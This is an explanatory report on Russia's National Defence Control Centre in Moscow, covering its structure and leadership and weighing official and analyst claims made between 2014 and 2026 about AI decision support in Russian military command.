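# Russia's National Defence Control Centre and claims of AI decision support in command

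## What the National Defence Control Centre is and what it does

The National Defence Control Centre is the top command post of the Russian armed forces. It stands on the Frunzenskaya embankment in Moscow, works around the clock, and has been on full duty since 1 December 2014. English-language writers also translate its name as "National Defense Management Center", and many use the Russian abbreviation, NTsUO. The centre belongs to the General Staff, which plans and directs military operations, so its immediate superior is the Chief of the General Staff, a post General Valery Gerasimov has held since 2012. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, and President Vladimir Putin, the supreme commander-in-chief, rank above Gerasimov. Belousov and Gerasimov were still in office on 5 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Putin announces senior military appointments* (2026).

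The centre handles command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to understand the situation, make decisions and give orders. *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces* (Waller and Gorenburg, 2024), a primer from the American research organisation CNA, describes the centre as both a physical place from which the General Staff carries out its plans and a bureaucratic body with its own coordinating role.

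Much of the detail available in English comes from *The Russian General Staff* by Blanc, Demus and colleagues (2023), a report from the RAND Corporation, another American research organisation. They finished their research in April 2022. The Defence Ministry publishes no organisational chart of the General Staff, so they pieced one together. They drew heavily on Russian statutes, speeches, the ministry's website and the Russian military press, so much of what outsiders can say about the centre's duties is the ministry's own account. That account is good evidence of the centre's mandate but weaker evidence of how well it works.

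### From the 2013 decision to full duty

Itar-Tass' *Russia's National Defense Control Center officially takes up combat duty* (2014) reports that Putin approved the centre's creation on 8 May 2013, while the Moscow Times' *Shoigu Breaks Ground on New Defense Building* (2014) refers to an order he signed in late 2013. These may be two documents, an approval and then an order with a deadline, but neither article makes this clear. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, laid the cornerstone on 20 January 2014. Work had to finish by the end of the year, and Shoigu ranked the project second among the ministry's priorities for 2014, behind military infrastructure in the Arctic.

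The centre began trial duty in April 2014, three months after the cornerstone ceremony. That pace is less surprising given that the centre drew on an existing building, command post and civilian model. *The NTsUO Chief* (2014), a post on a blog about Russian defence policy, points out that the site was the old headquarters building of the Ground Forces. The centre replaced the General Staff's Central Command Post, and Mikhail Mizintsev, who had run that post since August 2012, became the centre's first head. Blanc and colleagues trace the design to the management centre that Russia's emergencies ministry built while Shoigu was its minister.

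The centre began full duty on 1 December 2014 with a ceremony for the first shift. Putin first visited on 18 December, when the main business was a review of the year's arms deliveries.

### The three parts and the posts below them

One of the centre's three parts, the Strategic Nuclear Forces Command Centre, controls the use of nuclear weapons. The General Staff commands the strategic forces directly and oversees the regional commands that direct conventional forces.

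The Combat Control Centre has a much wider brief. Its staff follow the military and political situation abroad and the social and political situation inside Russia, forecast how threats will develop, and work out responses. They also control the use of the armed forces and other ministries' troops. Software that forecasts conflicts or recommends a course of action would be most obviously useful here.

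The third part, the Day-to-day Operations Management Centre, handles supply and support, which explains why Putin's visit to the command post focused on procurement. Staff across the National Defence Control Centre track readiness, training, recruitment, budgets, housing and medical care. They also watch arms production through roughly 700 video cameras at more than 500 defence-industry sites, figures that Blanc and colleagues take from a 2014 Russian military journal.

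The centre heads a hierarchy of smaller posts. Russia had five military districts when Waller and Gorenburg wrote, and each becomes a Joint Strategic Command in wartime. Each district headquarters has a regional defence centre. Operational formations such as armies have territorial centres, and divisions and brigades have command posts. Services such as the navy have their own control centres. District commanders report to the General Staff through the centre in Moscow, an arrangement that builds on the command reforms begun in 2008. Field units can connect using portable satellite videoconferencing equipment that carries classified conversations.

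The centre shares its work with the Main Operations Directorate, an older and more prestigious part of the General Staff. The directorate plans operations and turns the leadership's decisions into orders, while the centre coordinates their execution in real time. Blanc and colleagues saw responsibility for daily awareness of events, and for some daily decisions, moving from the directorate to the centre. They thought it too early to say whether the directorate would lose influence as a result, and suggested watching the careers of officers from each body. Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The Future of Russia’s Military Elite*, that the post of directorate chief seems to have grown in importance, since the last two appointees already held the rank of colonel general.

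During Russia's intervention in Syria, the centre connected the ministry, the forces in the field and the Kremlin, while a group led by officers from the Main Operations Directorate drew up the initial operational plans and oversaw the campaign. Analysts have credited the centre with a large part in Russia's success in Syria. Waller and Gorenburg write that the public knows little about the centre's work in the war in Ukraine.

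### Coordinating the civilian ministries

The centre's second task is to support coordination with bodies outside the armed forces. In a crisis, the Defence Ministry may need the railways, the emergencies ministry, the security services and regional governments to act together. In 2013 the General Staff became responsible for coordinating all federal executive bodies on defence, and the centre provides the technical means to do so. A presidential decree of 1 September 2014 set out how those bodies must exchange defence information with the ministry. The centre's staff then wrote standard report forms for all participants so that computers could process the incoming data in real time. Ministries can also post their own representatives to the centre's building.

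According to a Russian military newspaper cited by Blanc and colleagues, by 2019 the centre exchanged information with more than 70 federal bodies and over 1,300 state corporations and defence enterprises. These figures do not show what information they exchanged or how promptly. Real-time exchange of classified information between the military and Russia's regions seems to have begun only in 2020.

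It is also unclear how willingly the most powerful agencies joined in. In late 2014 the blogger who published *The NTsUO Chief* questioned how committed the Federal Security Service and the Interior Ministry were to the centre. The blogger also suspected that the centre had a political purpose, to give Putin better control of the armed agencies if a coup or mass protest threatened his rule. This is one observer's interpretation, but it fits the centre's formal duty to monitor the situation inside Russia. It is also consistent with a provision, reported by Waller and Gorenburg, under which nearly all internal security operations would come under the centre's jurisdiction in a major war.

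Coordinating other agencies gives the General Staff less authority than commanding them would. A 2020 amendment to its regulations required it to do part of its planning "together with federal executive authorities", which Blanc and colleagues read as a small concession to rival agencies. The General Staff may since have gained authority. In February 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Putin 'reshuffles' Russian military leadership during active phase of combat operations* (2026), citing the Institute for the Study of War, reported a decree that put the National Guard, an internal security force, under the General Staff. The General Staff would then give the force orders instead of having to seek its cooperation.

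### Who runs it

Mizintsev, a career staff officer with a background in reconnaissance, led the centre until September 2022, when he became a deputy defence minister. Major General Oleg Gorshenin succeeded him. It is hard to establish whether Gorshenin still holds the post.

OpenSanctions, a database that compiles sanctions lists, describes Gorshenin as head of the centre and a member of a presidential working group on the war in Ukraine, but such entries can remain unchanged after an appointment ends. The organisational chart that Waller and Gorenburg published in September 2024 instead lists Lieutenant General Stanislav Gadzhimagomedov for the centre, without explaining when or why the post changed hands.

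Evidence from 2026 does not resolve the conflict. Gorenburg and colleagues found that no one had been removed from the General Staff's leadership since 2018, including during the war. This counts against a dismissal at the centre but not against a routine transfer. The finding also fits poorly with the 2024 chart, which notes the arrest of the General Staff's head of communications in May 2024. Xinhua's account of the August 2026 reshuffle does not mention the centre. The sanctions record lists Gorshenin as the centre's head, but his current position is unconfirmed.

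### The problem Shoigu described

On the day the centre opened, Shoigu told senior officers that the existing control system was not working to its full potential, according to Interfax's *National Defense Control Center important step in national interests* (2014). He said the centre would be a step towards "a common information space" for defence, so decisions would take less time to make and carry out. Itar-Tass quoted him on continuous analysis of the situation and rapid coordination of federal bodies. Before construction began, he had also promised the country's leaders well-founded proposals and a real-time reaction to crises.

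The second of these aims depends on the first. A common information space means that every headquarters and ministry works from the same current data. Previously, each kept its own records and passed summaries upward. Faster decisions mean a shorter decision cycle, which is the time and steps from detecting something, through assessing it and deciding, to acting on it. In these remarks, Shoigu did not say how long the cycle took in 2014 or how much shorter it should become, so the promise is hard to check. He did not mention AI in them either.

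He mostly described the functions of an automated control system, which in Russian usage means networked software and equipment that passes data and orders between headquarters, sensors and weapons. It need not contain any AI, so a program that copies a brigade's position onto the map at district headquarters would count. Decision support means software that gathers information, forecasts or recommends while a person decides. The two overlap, since a shared map also helps a commander decide, and official language about "automation" can easily make it unclear which is meant.

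Blanc and colleagues describe a General Staff that tightly controls information and treats knowledge as a currency. No equipment can remove this obstacle, because officers with that habit can fill in a standard form and still leave out what matters.

### One report, from a district to the minister

An invented example makes the difference between automation and AI easier to see. The event, the timings and the exact route are all illustrative.

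Suppose a drone sets fire to an ammunition depot in the Central Military District. The duty officer of the nearest brigade reports it to the army headquarters above it, which informs the district, which informs the centre in Moscow, which informs the minister. If somebody at each of these four steps spends ten minutes retyping the message and telephoning it onward, and another five judging whether it is credible and who needs to know, the minister hears about the fire an hour after the first report.

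If the brigade officer instead enters the report once, on a standard form in a database that all the headquarters share, this saves the forty minutes of copying. The judgement still takes twenty minutes of work, but some of it can happen in parallel because the district and Moscow see the entry at the same moment. The duty shift in Moscow can call up a list of other depots within drone range, the air defence units near them and the trains due to pass. The emergencies ministry's representative sees the same entry. The minister speaks to the district commander by video and decides to close the railway line, and the order goes back down the same network.

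All of this is valuable and can be done without AI, using databases, standard forms and video links, provided that people keep the records up to date.

AI would start to be useful when no record contains the answer. For example, forty other messages might arrive in the same hour, some as free text and some as drone footage, with two disagreeing about which depot is on fire. A language model could extract the place, time and damage from the free text and flag the contradiction. An image-recognition model could match the footage to a site. Another model, trained on earlier attacks, might estimate whether this strike is the first of a series and which depot is likely to be hit next. Planning software could then rank the options of dispersing the ammunition, moving air defences or stopping trains.

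Even a statement that the centre forecasts conflicts is not sure evidence of AI. The General Staff has long assigned numbers to the strengths of possible opponents and modelled how hypothetical wars would unfold, a practice that Soviet officers developed under the name "correlation of forces". The statement could refer to this older method, modern machine learning, or a mix of both.

Officers also have to handle the two kinds of output differently. A database query returns what somebody entered, so an officer can trace a mistake to its source. A model's estimate of the next target may be wrong even when every input is right, so the duty shift in Moscow has to decide how far to trust it before the minister acts. Checking it carefully uses up some of the time that the network saved.

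## What Russian officials and contractors have claimed

When the centre opened, Shoigu talked about faster decisions and shared data. Later claims, made by officials, contractors and commentators between 2014 and 2026, went further and described a computer that forecasts wars, software that ranks courses of action, a language model for headquarters staff and AI that recommends targets. Only the older claims name the centre, and the latest of these dates from January 2020.

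### The supercomputer

The first claims were about computing capacity. In 2014 Shoigu told the news agency RIA Novosti that the centre's machine could store 19 times as much data as the Pentagon and process the contents of 50 Russian State Libraries every second, according to *Army's brain*, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. RT says the library holds over 17 million books. If a book holds about a megabyte of text, 50 libraries come to about 850 terabytes. At that rate per second, the machine could read its reported store of 236 petabytes (236,000 terabytes) in under five minutes, so the library claim is probably a figure of speech.

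Better-known figures emerged after the television channel Rossiya 24 broadcast a documentary about the centre in December 2016. Later accounts link Shoigu with a speed of 16 petaflops and a capacity of 236 petabytes, but the state news agency TASS quoted him at length from the film and gave neither figure. RT attributes the 236 petabytes to the channel. *A new supercomputer has been developed in Russia* (2017), a short item on ict.az, relays both figures from a Russian computing magazine. It is therefore doubtful that the speed came from the minister.

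Shoigu said that the machine had an open architecture, so engineers could add or remove blocks, and that the centre was using less than half its capacity. He seemed to blame the volume of software needed to use it effectively. He said the machine makes forecasts by analysing past operations such as NATO's in Yugoslavia, including where the fleet gathered and how far missiles travelled. If the machine calculated from new reports that a situation was "similar by 90%" to Serbia's, he said, commanders would know of the threat and take measures.

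This was a conditional example of what the machine could do, and Shoigu did not cite a conflict that it had forecast, but RT reported in its headline that the supercomputer "helps predict wars". The hardware was evidently installed, but that does not show how well the forecasting worked.

A 90% match also doesn't mean a 90% chance of war. Suppose analysts give the software 100 military build-ups, five of which ended in war. If it flags all five, but also flags ten of the 95 that turned out to be exercises or bluffs, only a third of its alarms are right. An outsider would need the numbers of both hits and false alarms to judge how useful the forecasts are, and nobody has published either.

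The speed is even weaker evidence of AI. One petaflop is a quadrillion (a million billion) arithmetic operations a second on numbers with decimal places. Neural networks need a great deal of such arithmetic, but so do weather forecasts and simulations of explosions. An ordinary office computer might be able to compare troop movements with a few dozen past wars. The software, the quality of the records and whether anybody had tested the forecasts would matter more. By the mid-2020s, a couple of dozen specialised chips could match the centre's speed in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

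Sixteen petaflops would still have been remarkable for a Russian machine at the time. The usual measure is the Linpack benchmark, which times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations. The international TOP500 list ranks machines by this benchmark, and the third-placed machine in mid-2013 reached 17.17 petaflops, according to the Presidential Library's *Information technology abroad*. A Moscow State University machine with a measured 1.85 petaflops led *Текущий рейтинг* (2015) ("Current ranking"), a Russian ranking dated 31 March 2015, four months after the centre opened. If the sixteen-petaflop figure is right, the centre's computer was almost nine times faster than that machine.

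No independent measurement or ranking of the centre's machine has come to light. This doesn't disprove the figure, since a military command post has little reason to submit its computer to a public ranking. But the ict.az item doesn't specify whether 16 petaflops was a measured speed or a theoretical peak, and the two can differ a lot. The university's machine had a peak of 2.58 petaflops. Civilian Russian supercomputing shows no sign of hidden strength either. HSE University's *HSE Supercomputer Doubles Its Performance* describes a later machine with a peak of two petaflops that ranked sixth among the most powerful systems in the former Soviet states. According to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), Russia is behind in the largest class of supercomputers.

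The military commentator Aleksey Leonkov went further than the minister. Around the start of 2018, he told RT that the centre "already has many elements that could be called AI-related". According to the article, self-teaching algorithms sort and summarise reports from base commanders, satellite images and national statistics, which helps most with logistics. This is the clearest public claim that AI was in use at the centre, but it comes from a commentator, and two years later a contractor still described AI there as a future addition.

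### The 2019 system that ranks courses of action

In November 2019 the newspaper Izvestia reported on a different system, the "combat control information system" (Russian abbreviation ISBU). It was intended for commanders of military districts and of armies, one level below. The fullest account in English is *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control*, published in Eurasia Daily Monitor by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation.

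Russian regulations require a commander to weigh many factors before a battle, including the strength of friendly forces, intelligence on the enemy, roads, weather, ammunition and morale. The ISBU gathers these as numbers and calculates several possible plans for which forces to send in which direction, what to shell, where to hold reserves, and how to supply the troops and evacuate the wounded. It then ranks the plans by criteria the commander can choose, such as a quick result, low losses or low use of supplies.

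Viktor Murakhovsky, the editor of a Russian defence magazine, described the system to Izvestia and placed the AI mainly in one step, estimating whether troops can take a given area or line. He said its main task was to automate calculations that staff officers had done almost by hand, and that the accuracy depends on the source data and the algorithms. Much of what he described is therefore the older practice of calculating the balance of forces, done faster and with more variables.

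There is little evidence that the ISBU was in service. The defence news site Army Recognition, citing Izvestia, reported that the army had tested the system since 2018 and was now operating it. The site attributed the mention of AI to "several Defense Ministry sources", none of them named. The Russian site Military Review noted in *Information system of combat control in the domestic and foreign press* that Izvestia had not specified which formations had the system.

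As other outlets repeated the story, they attributed it to more official sources. Eurasia Daily Monitor opened by saying that the Defence Ministry "has announced" a breakthrough. *Artificial intelligence IQ Over 9,000* (2019), a news item from the Russian software association RUSSOFT, quoted a ministry "statement" about data arriving from soldiers, equipment and drones. Eurasia Daily Monitor attributed nearly the same words to Denis Kuskov, the head of a telecoms analysis company. RUSSOFT also wrote that the army "will get" the system, while Army Recognition reported that it was already working. No ministry statement on the ISBU has been found, so the only known sources for the claim are unnamed officials and two outside experts.

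Eurasia Daily Monitor concluded that Russian command was now faster than NATO's and that the gap would grow. Military Review then reported this approvingly as a foreign admission that Russia was ahead. Neither publication added a test result or a user's account to what Izvestia had printed.

The ISBU's link to the centre is indirect. Eurasia Daily Monitor describes a related automated control system, Akatsiya-M, for which the ministry had allocated more than 21 billion roubles (about $330 million). It shows an army's headquarters the state of friendly and enemy forces, carries orders down, and exchanges data with the centre in real time. It could therefore supply the centre with information, but this does not show that the ISBU's ranking software is used in Moscow. Army Recognition summarised an Izvestia report on another new function, also meant for commanders in the field, which picks firing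 positions out of the enemy's reach and was tested at the Tsentr-2019 exercise.

### The upgrade contract of January 2020

The most specific claim about AI at the centre came from Pavel Laptayev, who headed RTI, a contractor that was also upgrading Russia's missile-warning radars. In TASS's *AI to assist Russian military brass in decision-making, says hi-tech manufacturer*, dated 22 January, he said that RTI had a big contract to upgrade the centre and write special software for it that would include elements of AI. The article gives no year, but it can be inferred from a companion interview published the same day, in which TASS quoted him on a radar project that "will be finished in 2020".

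Laptayev said the military did not plan to delegate decisions to AI. He said the software would give officers the information they needed to make a sound decision by showing them which forces and means they had and the situation in subordinate units.

A well-kept database could provide most of that without any AI. Laptayev did not mention forecasts or recommendations, so even by the contractor's account the planned system was more modest than the one Shoigu had described three years earlier. Laptayev described RTI's work to move the centre to Russian software and processors as already under way, but he spoke of the AI in the future tense.

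The contract's outcome is not publicly known. No reports have surfaced that RTI delivered the AI software, that the ministry accepted it, or that the contract was cancelled.

### A language model for headquarters staff

By 2026 the ministry's main spokesman on the subject was Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital and technological development. On 17 July he told the ministry's board that the ministry had launched a local recommendation system built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. According to *В Минобороны России рассказали о внедрении ИИ и новых цифровых систем* (2026), a report in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, military command bodies were using the system in their daily work and the programme was ahead of schedule.

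Shcherbinin's claim is stronger than Laptayev's because it describes actual use. "Local" presumably means that the model runs on the ministry's own computers, so staff don't send classified text to an outside company. "Command bodies" is broad and could well include the centre, but Shcherbinin did not name it. He also did not say what the system recommends, which could be anything from a regulation to cite to where to send a division.

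AI is more likely to be used for paperwork. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites an analysis in which documents take up more than 55% of the time commanders spend planning and carrying out a mission. A language model that drafts and searches texts would save some of that time.

The same study found no certified military AI tools for text in operational use. It appeared before Shcherbinin's speech, so the ministry may have introduced the system in the meantime. Alternatively, staff may use it for routine office work under looser rules than a combat system would need. The July claim is consistent with CSIS's forecast that the military would adapt existing commercial models and run them on its own hardware.

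RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о концепции цифровой трансформации ВС России* (2026) also reports, from the same meeting, that many central command bodies now had a deputy head for digital transformation. These posts show that the ministry takes the programme seriously, regardless of what the software can do so far.

### AI that recommends targets and weapons

Shcherbinin made his most ambitious statements in an interview of 24 November 2026. According to a summary in the business newspaper Kommersant, *Замминистра обороны рассказал о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026), he described systems that combine data from technical sensors, open sources and satellites into a constantly updated model of the situation. He said the AI identifies objects and works out how they are connected. It can then recommend what to strike or suppress and which available weapons to use, based on their speed,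 range, accuracy and cost.

For example, such software might rank a fast missile above a cheap drone against a moving air-defence launcher, because the drone would arrive too late, but rank the drone first against a parked lorry. The ranking is ordinary arithmetic, but recognising the launcher from scattered and partly contradictory data is harder and needs AI.

Shcherbinin's examples were products of two American companies, Palantir and Anduril, and he said that NATO countries and both sides in Ukraine used similar technology. Of Russia, he said, "We are also working in this direction". He said the ministry was introducing such systems and that some were in combat trials, but he did not specify which functions were in trials, where, or with what results.

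State media made the claim sound bigger. RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026) described AI that makes it possible to take decisions on the battlefield, but its quotes from Shcherbinin do not mention AI taking decisions, and Kommersant's summary mentions only recommendations.

These reports don't mention the centre either. No known Russian statement from 2025 or 2026 connects AI with the centre by name.

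| Date | Speaker | Claim | System | Status claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Shoigu, defence minister | Computer compares current events with past wars | The centre | Installed; forecasting described with a hypothetical case |
| About the start of 2018 | Leonkov, commentator | Self-teaching algorithms summarise incoming data | The centre | In use |
| November 2019 | Unnamed ministry sources | Software ranks courses of action | Military districts and armies | In use or still to come, depending on the outlet |
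| January 2020 | Laptayev, head of RTI | AI elements help officers to decide | The centre | Planned, under contract |
| July 2026 | Shcherbinin, deputy minister | Language model gives recommendations | Unnamed command bodies | In daily use |
| November 2026 | Shcherbinin | AI combines sources and recommends targets and weapons | Unnamed systems | Being introduced, partly in combat trials |

### How far to trust such statements

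Official statements are good evidence of what the ministry wants and where it puts money and people. RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны назвали ИИ ключевым фактором военного преимущества* (2026) quotes Shcherbinin calling AI a key factor in military advantage, and the new digital deputies suggest that he meant it. The statements also consistently describe people as making the decisions. In the 2019 account the commander chose among ranked options, in 2020 officers kept the decision, and in 2026 the software made recommendations. The statements are fair evidence of policy, but they do not show how often a tired officer simply accepts the first option on the list.

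The statements contain almost no information about how well the software performs. None includes an error rate, a number of users or a comparison of decisions made with and without the software. The ministry often gives figures that nobody can check. In the same month as the documentary, Shoigu announced that the "combat possibilities" of the armed forces had grown by 14% during 2016, but the blog Russian Defense Policy (2017) pointed out that he gave no starting point.

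Russian Defense Policy (2018) lists the ministry's claimed achievements for 2017, including that the army's tactical command system now met requirements and had done well in training. But CSIS later described the same system as having unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming.

Claims about these systems can be overstated without a minister lying. RTI had a contract to justify and presumably hoped for others. Lower in the hierarchy, Meduza's *Putin orders military to build integrated information network for battlefield coordination* (2024) relays a pro-war blogger's complaint that the military tests new equipment under over-controlled conditions because officers fear personal liability if they damage it. A minister who reads the results of such tests may sincerely believe them. Murakhovsky, who had explained the ISBU hopefully in 2019, argued by 2024 that commanders were resisting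 an effective information network because it would make it harder to lie about losses.

The ministry also has reason to keep quiet, because an enemy who knew which signs the centre's software is meant to detect could hide or fake them. The silence since 2020 could therefore mean that RTI's AI failed, that it works and is secret, or that the project became something else. Public statements are not enough to tell which.

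In the full Kommersant interview, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*, Sotak (2026) asked Shcherbinin what Svod, the army's new set of services for sharing battlefield information, does not do. He said it keeps troops informed but does not provide automated command of forces. Admissions like this, which narrow a claim, deserve more trust because the speaker gains little from them.

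## What Western studies of Russian military writing and reform conclude

Russian officers discuss command more frankly when writing for one another than ministers do on television. Western analysts therefore read the General Staff's journals, along with technical standards, exercise reports and decrees, to try to infer how Russian headquarters make decisions and what their software does. The analysts disagree, and the most admiring accounts date from 2019 and 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Later accounts are less favourable.

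### The favourable reading

The fullest favourable account is the Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* (2021). It argues that the reforms begun in 2008 left the old command system barely recognisable. In the early 2000s, headquarters still ran on paper. The reformers merged the military districts into four and put nearly all the forces in each under one wartime commander. They also cut the number of stages an order passes through from 16 to five. The centre was added at the top of the new system in 2014.

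None of this required AI, and most of the gain in that example comes from removing people from the chain.

Current Russian regulations are secret, so the study's account of the decision process is deduced from command structures, Russian military publications and conversations with officers. Western officers who had worked alongside Russians in the Balkans observed that a NATO commander and staff start planning as soon as information begins to arrive, while Russian commanders tend to wait until they have as much as they think they need and rely less on their staffs. A network that delivers information sooner would let Russian commanders start planning sooner. But if an enemy disrupts the network, some of them may have no training in how to start without it.

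There is little evidence that decisions became faster. The Jamestown Foundation study relays figures from a Russian article about a tactical control system in development since 2000: a command cycle three times shorter, combat reports processed within five minutes, and a decision made and drawn on the map within an hour. The study then concludes that Russia has finally achieved the speed it wanted. Figures like these describe what a system should do, and the study gives no timings from an exercise or a war.

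The same study includes caveats that weaken the case for calling the change a "revolution". Only part of the force had the new equipment. The centre was still "a work in progress" and would probably not be fully connected to the command posts below it until 2027. Each service also tended to pass information up its own chain of command without sharing it with the other services, a habit that a general from the General Staff's academy attacked at a conference in 2016. A year later, two Russian specialists complained that the armed forces had no equivalent of NATO's document on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's data. They warned that Russia might lose command and control altogether in a war between networked armies.

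Eurasia Daily Monitor was more enthusiastic in 2019, basing much of its case on Akatsiya-M, the army-level control system that exchanges data with the centre. The military tested Akatsiya-M that September in Tsentr-2019, a large strategic exercise, together with its airborne forces version and the tactical system. The test also covered protection against malware. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021), a CNA study for the US Defense Department, described Akatsiya-M as reportedly the basis of the automated control system for the whole armed forces. Russia was still equipping its operational units with it at that point.

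This suggests that the centre was receiving data more steadily from below, but neither source describes AI in Akatsiya-M. In another exercise, in June 2019, a control system linked air defences, aircraft and ships in Crimea against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. Edmonds and colleagues note that human operators still ran the system and that the ministry expected to add AI later.

### Why officers want AI in command

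Edmonds and colleagues spent a year following Russian legal documents, official statements, military journals and company information. For the military chapters they relied more heavily on Russian news reports, and they warn that many people who speak about AI in Russia don't understand it well. Their study is more informative about Russian motives than about the technology itself.

The main motive was speed. Russian strategists had watched American air campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya, and they expected a war with the United States to open the same way, with salvos of precision missiles. The missiles would arrive from different directions and at different speeds and heights, and some officers thought only AI could sort them in time. Russia also needed to fix an older weakness. The Soviet army had enormous firepower but struggled to see the battlefield, and the 2008 war with Georgia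 showed that the Russian army still had this problem.

*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023), a study of Russian defence AI written at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, found the same emphasis on rapid decisions in speeches by Putin and Shoigu. Zysk describes the motives as a mixture of hope that AI would narrow the gap with the West faster than conventional rearmament could and fear that the West would succeed with AI first.

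*Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), a review for the NATO Defense College, summarises a sceptical article by Major General V. M. Burenok in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's main journal. Burenok, who had headed one of the ministry's research institutes, complained of a "fashionable tendency" to describe any system with a little simple programming as AI. In his view, AI has to learn, adapt and decide when information is incomplete and the situation keeps changing. He wrote that automation in command had so far only prepared the initial information for a commander's decision.

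Burenok argued that in war "similar situations do not repeat themselves", so nobody can write algorithms to suit every case. But the forecasts that Shoigu's conflict-warning computer supposedly makes for the centre depend on situations being similar enough to compare. According to Edmonds and colleagues, Shoigu returned to the idea in December 2019. He described a database of past conflicts that acts as an "alarm clock", and said the system also recommends a response based on earlier mistakes. Edmonds and colleagues compared this with a research programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, that aimed to recognise complex events from typical sequences of smaller ones. Earlier such systems had either failed to match the patterns to real events or needed too much training by hand. Edmonds and colleagues found almost nothing on how the Russian system encoded past wars or learned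 from mistakes.

Sixteen months after Shoigu's statement, Burenok listed five remaining obstacles to military AI in Russia and elsewhere. The first was how to collect and formalise knowledge about the military and political situation so that a machine could identify threats. The others were modelling human reasoning about a battle, conversing with officers in ordinary language, planning from a constant flow of mixed data, and learning while in use. The more likely explanation for the apparent conflict with Shoigu's statement is that Shoigu's system was a searchable database with some comparison software, which Burenok would not have counted as AI. Burenok also may not have known what software the centre ran.

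Russian views also differed on how much control to give AI. Putin called AI systems "faithful assistants" that people must control, while the head of the General Staff's academy thought greater autonomy for military robots was inevitable. Burenok argued in a 2018 article he co-wrote that AI lacked the training data to find the creative, high-risk solutions expected of a good commander. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear account of where human control would end.

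The time pressure is greatest in nuclear command, where leaders may have minutes to respond to a warning. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian researcher, wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council in 2019 that elements of AI already supported management decisions about the strategic nuclear forces. He expected machine learning to help assess an attack, move forces out of danger and plan retaliation. Perimeter is the Soviet-built system for ordering a retaliatory launch if the leadership is dead or cut off. Stefanovich wrote that it keeps a human in the chain, and Edmonds and colleagues also describe it as semi-automatic. He worried more about officers who formally make the decision but rely entirely on a machine's conclusions to understand the situation. None of these sources reports AI decision-support software in the centre's own nuclear command post.

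The CNA and Norwegian studies both rely on one press report for their statements about AI at the centre, so they are not independent confirmations that it is in use. Edmonds and colleagues write in one passage that the centre "purportedly uses AI" to collect and organise information, and in another that it "could" do so. Both passages cite the same item from the Russian news site Regnum, dated 27 January 2020. Zysk writes that the centre "reportedly" applies AI, citing the CNA study and a press report with the same title as Regnum's. The Regnum item appeared five days after the interview in which RTI's head promised that the centre would have AI elements, and may only retell that interview.

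Zysk's overall judgement was cautious. The few AI-enabled systems Russia had deployed suggested that its military AI was at an early stage, and the war had shown how conservative the military remained. Civilian funding for AI was also falling. A 2019 government plan put the cost of developing AI at 56.8 billion roubles over four years, or roughly 14 billion a year. The December 2022 version allowed about 24.6 billion over seven years, or roughly 3.5 billion a year. Zysk could not tell whether military spending on AI had also fallen.

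### The planned "intelligent component"

The most detailed study of the strategic level is Kateryna Bondar's, which CSIS published in February 2026. Bondar read Russian military journals and official statements, and followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where engineers and volunteers discuss military software. At the strategic level, Bondar describes a planned automated control system that would connect everyone from front-line units to the strategic leadership, but never names the centre.

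Russian military authors want to add what they call an "intelligent component" to this system. It would use all the data in the network to forecast how a battle will go, including how far and how fast troops will advance and what losses they will take. It would then put the forecasts on a map and develop alternative courses of action for both sides, and the commander would choose.

Suppose an army commander can attack along either of two roads. The component might forecast an advance of 12 kilometres with 400 casualties on the northern road and 7 kilometres with 150 casualties on the southern, and show how the enemy could respond to each. (The numbers are invented.) The commander would still have to judge whether five more kilometres are worth 250 more casualties, and whether to believe the forecast.

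In 2019, Izvestia's sources described much of this as a function of the combat control information system, but more than six years later CSIS still described it as an aim. Either the system did less than the newspaper reported, or it never came into wide enough use for military authors to consider the problem solved.

Some of the foundations exist. The ministry has spent about two decades writing standards for terminology, system design, data handling, and hardware and software compatibility. It also replaced Microsoft Windows with Astra Linux, a Russian operating system built on open-source code. The company RusBITech began developing it in 2008, and the ministry adopted it in 2013 as the common platform for automated control systems. The ministry can inspect and change the source code to meet its own security rules, and the system runs on Russian processors. A shared operating system makes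 it easier to install a new program at many headquarters, but programs that run on it may still be unable to read each other's data.

The obstacles Bondar describes are mostly organisational. The ministry still gives much of the work to Soviet-era state research institutes, which are good at missiles and electronic warfare equipment but lack the people and methods for modern software. Before programming starts, officials survey future users' needs, often by sending paper questionnaires to many offices. The answers arrive late and don't fit together. Several organisations own parts of the data, and none is clearly responsible for all of it. The standards are partly out of date and leave gaps on interoperability and data management. The two Russian specialists made a similar complaint in 2017.

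These problems would be more serious for an AI system than for an ordinary one. An officer who sees two different strengths for the same brigade can telephone to check, but a forecasting model would use one of the figures to produce a confident estimate of losses.

### Images are ahead of text

Progress also varies by type of AI. Russian assessments cited by CSIS rate the analysis of images, sound and other sensor signals at technology readiness levels 6 to 9, and the analysis of text at levels 1 to 3. The scale runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use).

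The gap has practical causes. A drone programme produces huge amounts of footage, and a strike soon shows whether the software recognised a tank correctly. Developers also have shared tools such as Platform-GNS, a Russian software package for building image-recognition networks. It is free to defence companies and ministry organisations, and a specialised version runs on Russian processors. Military text is harder to train software on because it is secret and full of abbreviations and implied meaning, and there is no similarly quick way to check whether a summary is right. Certified tools are also lacking, and Bondar found that searching documents by meaning and drafting useful recommendations for commanders were far from operational use.

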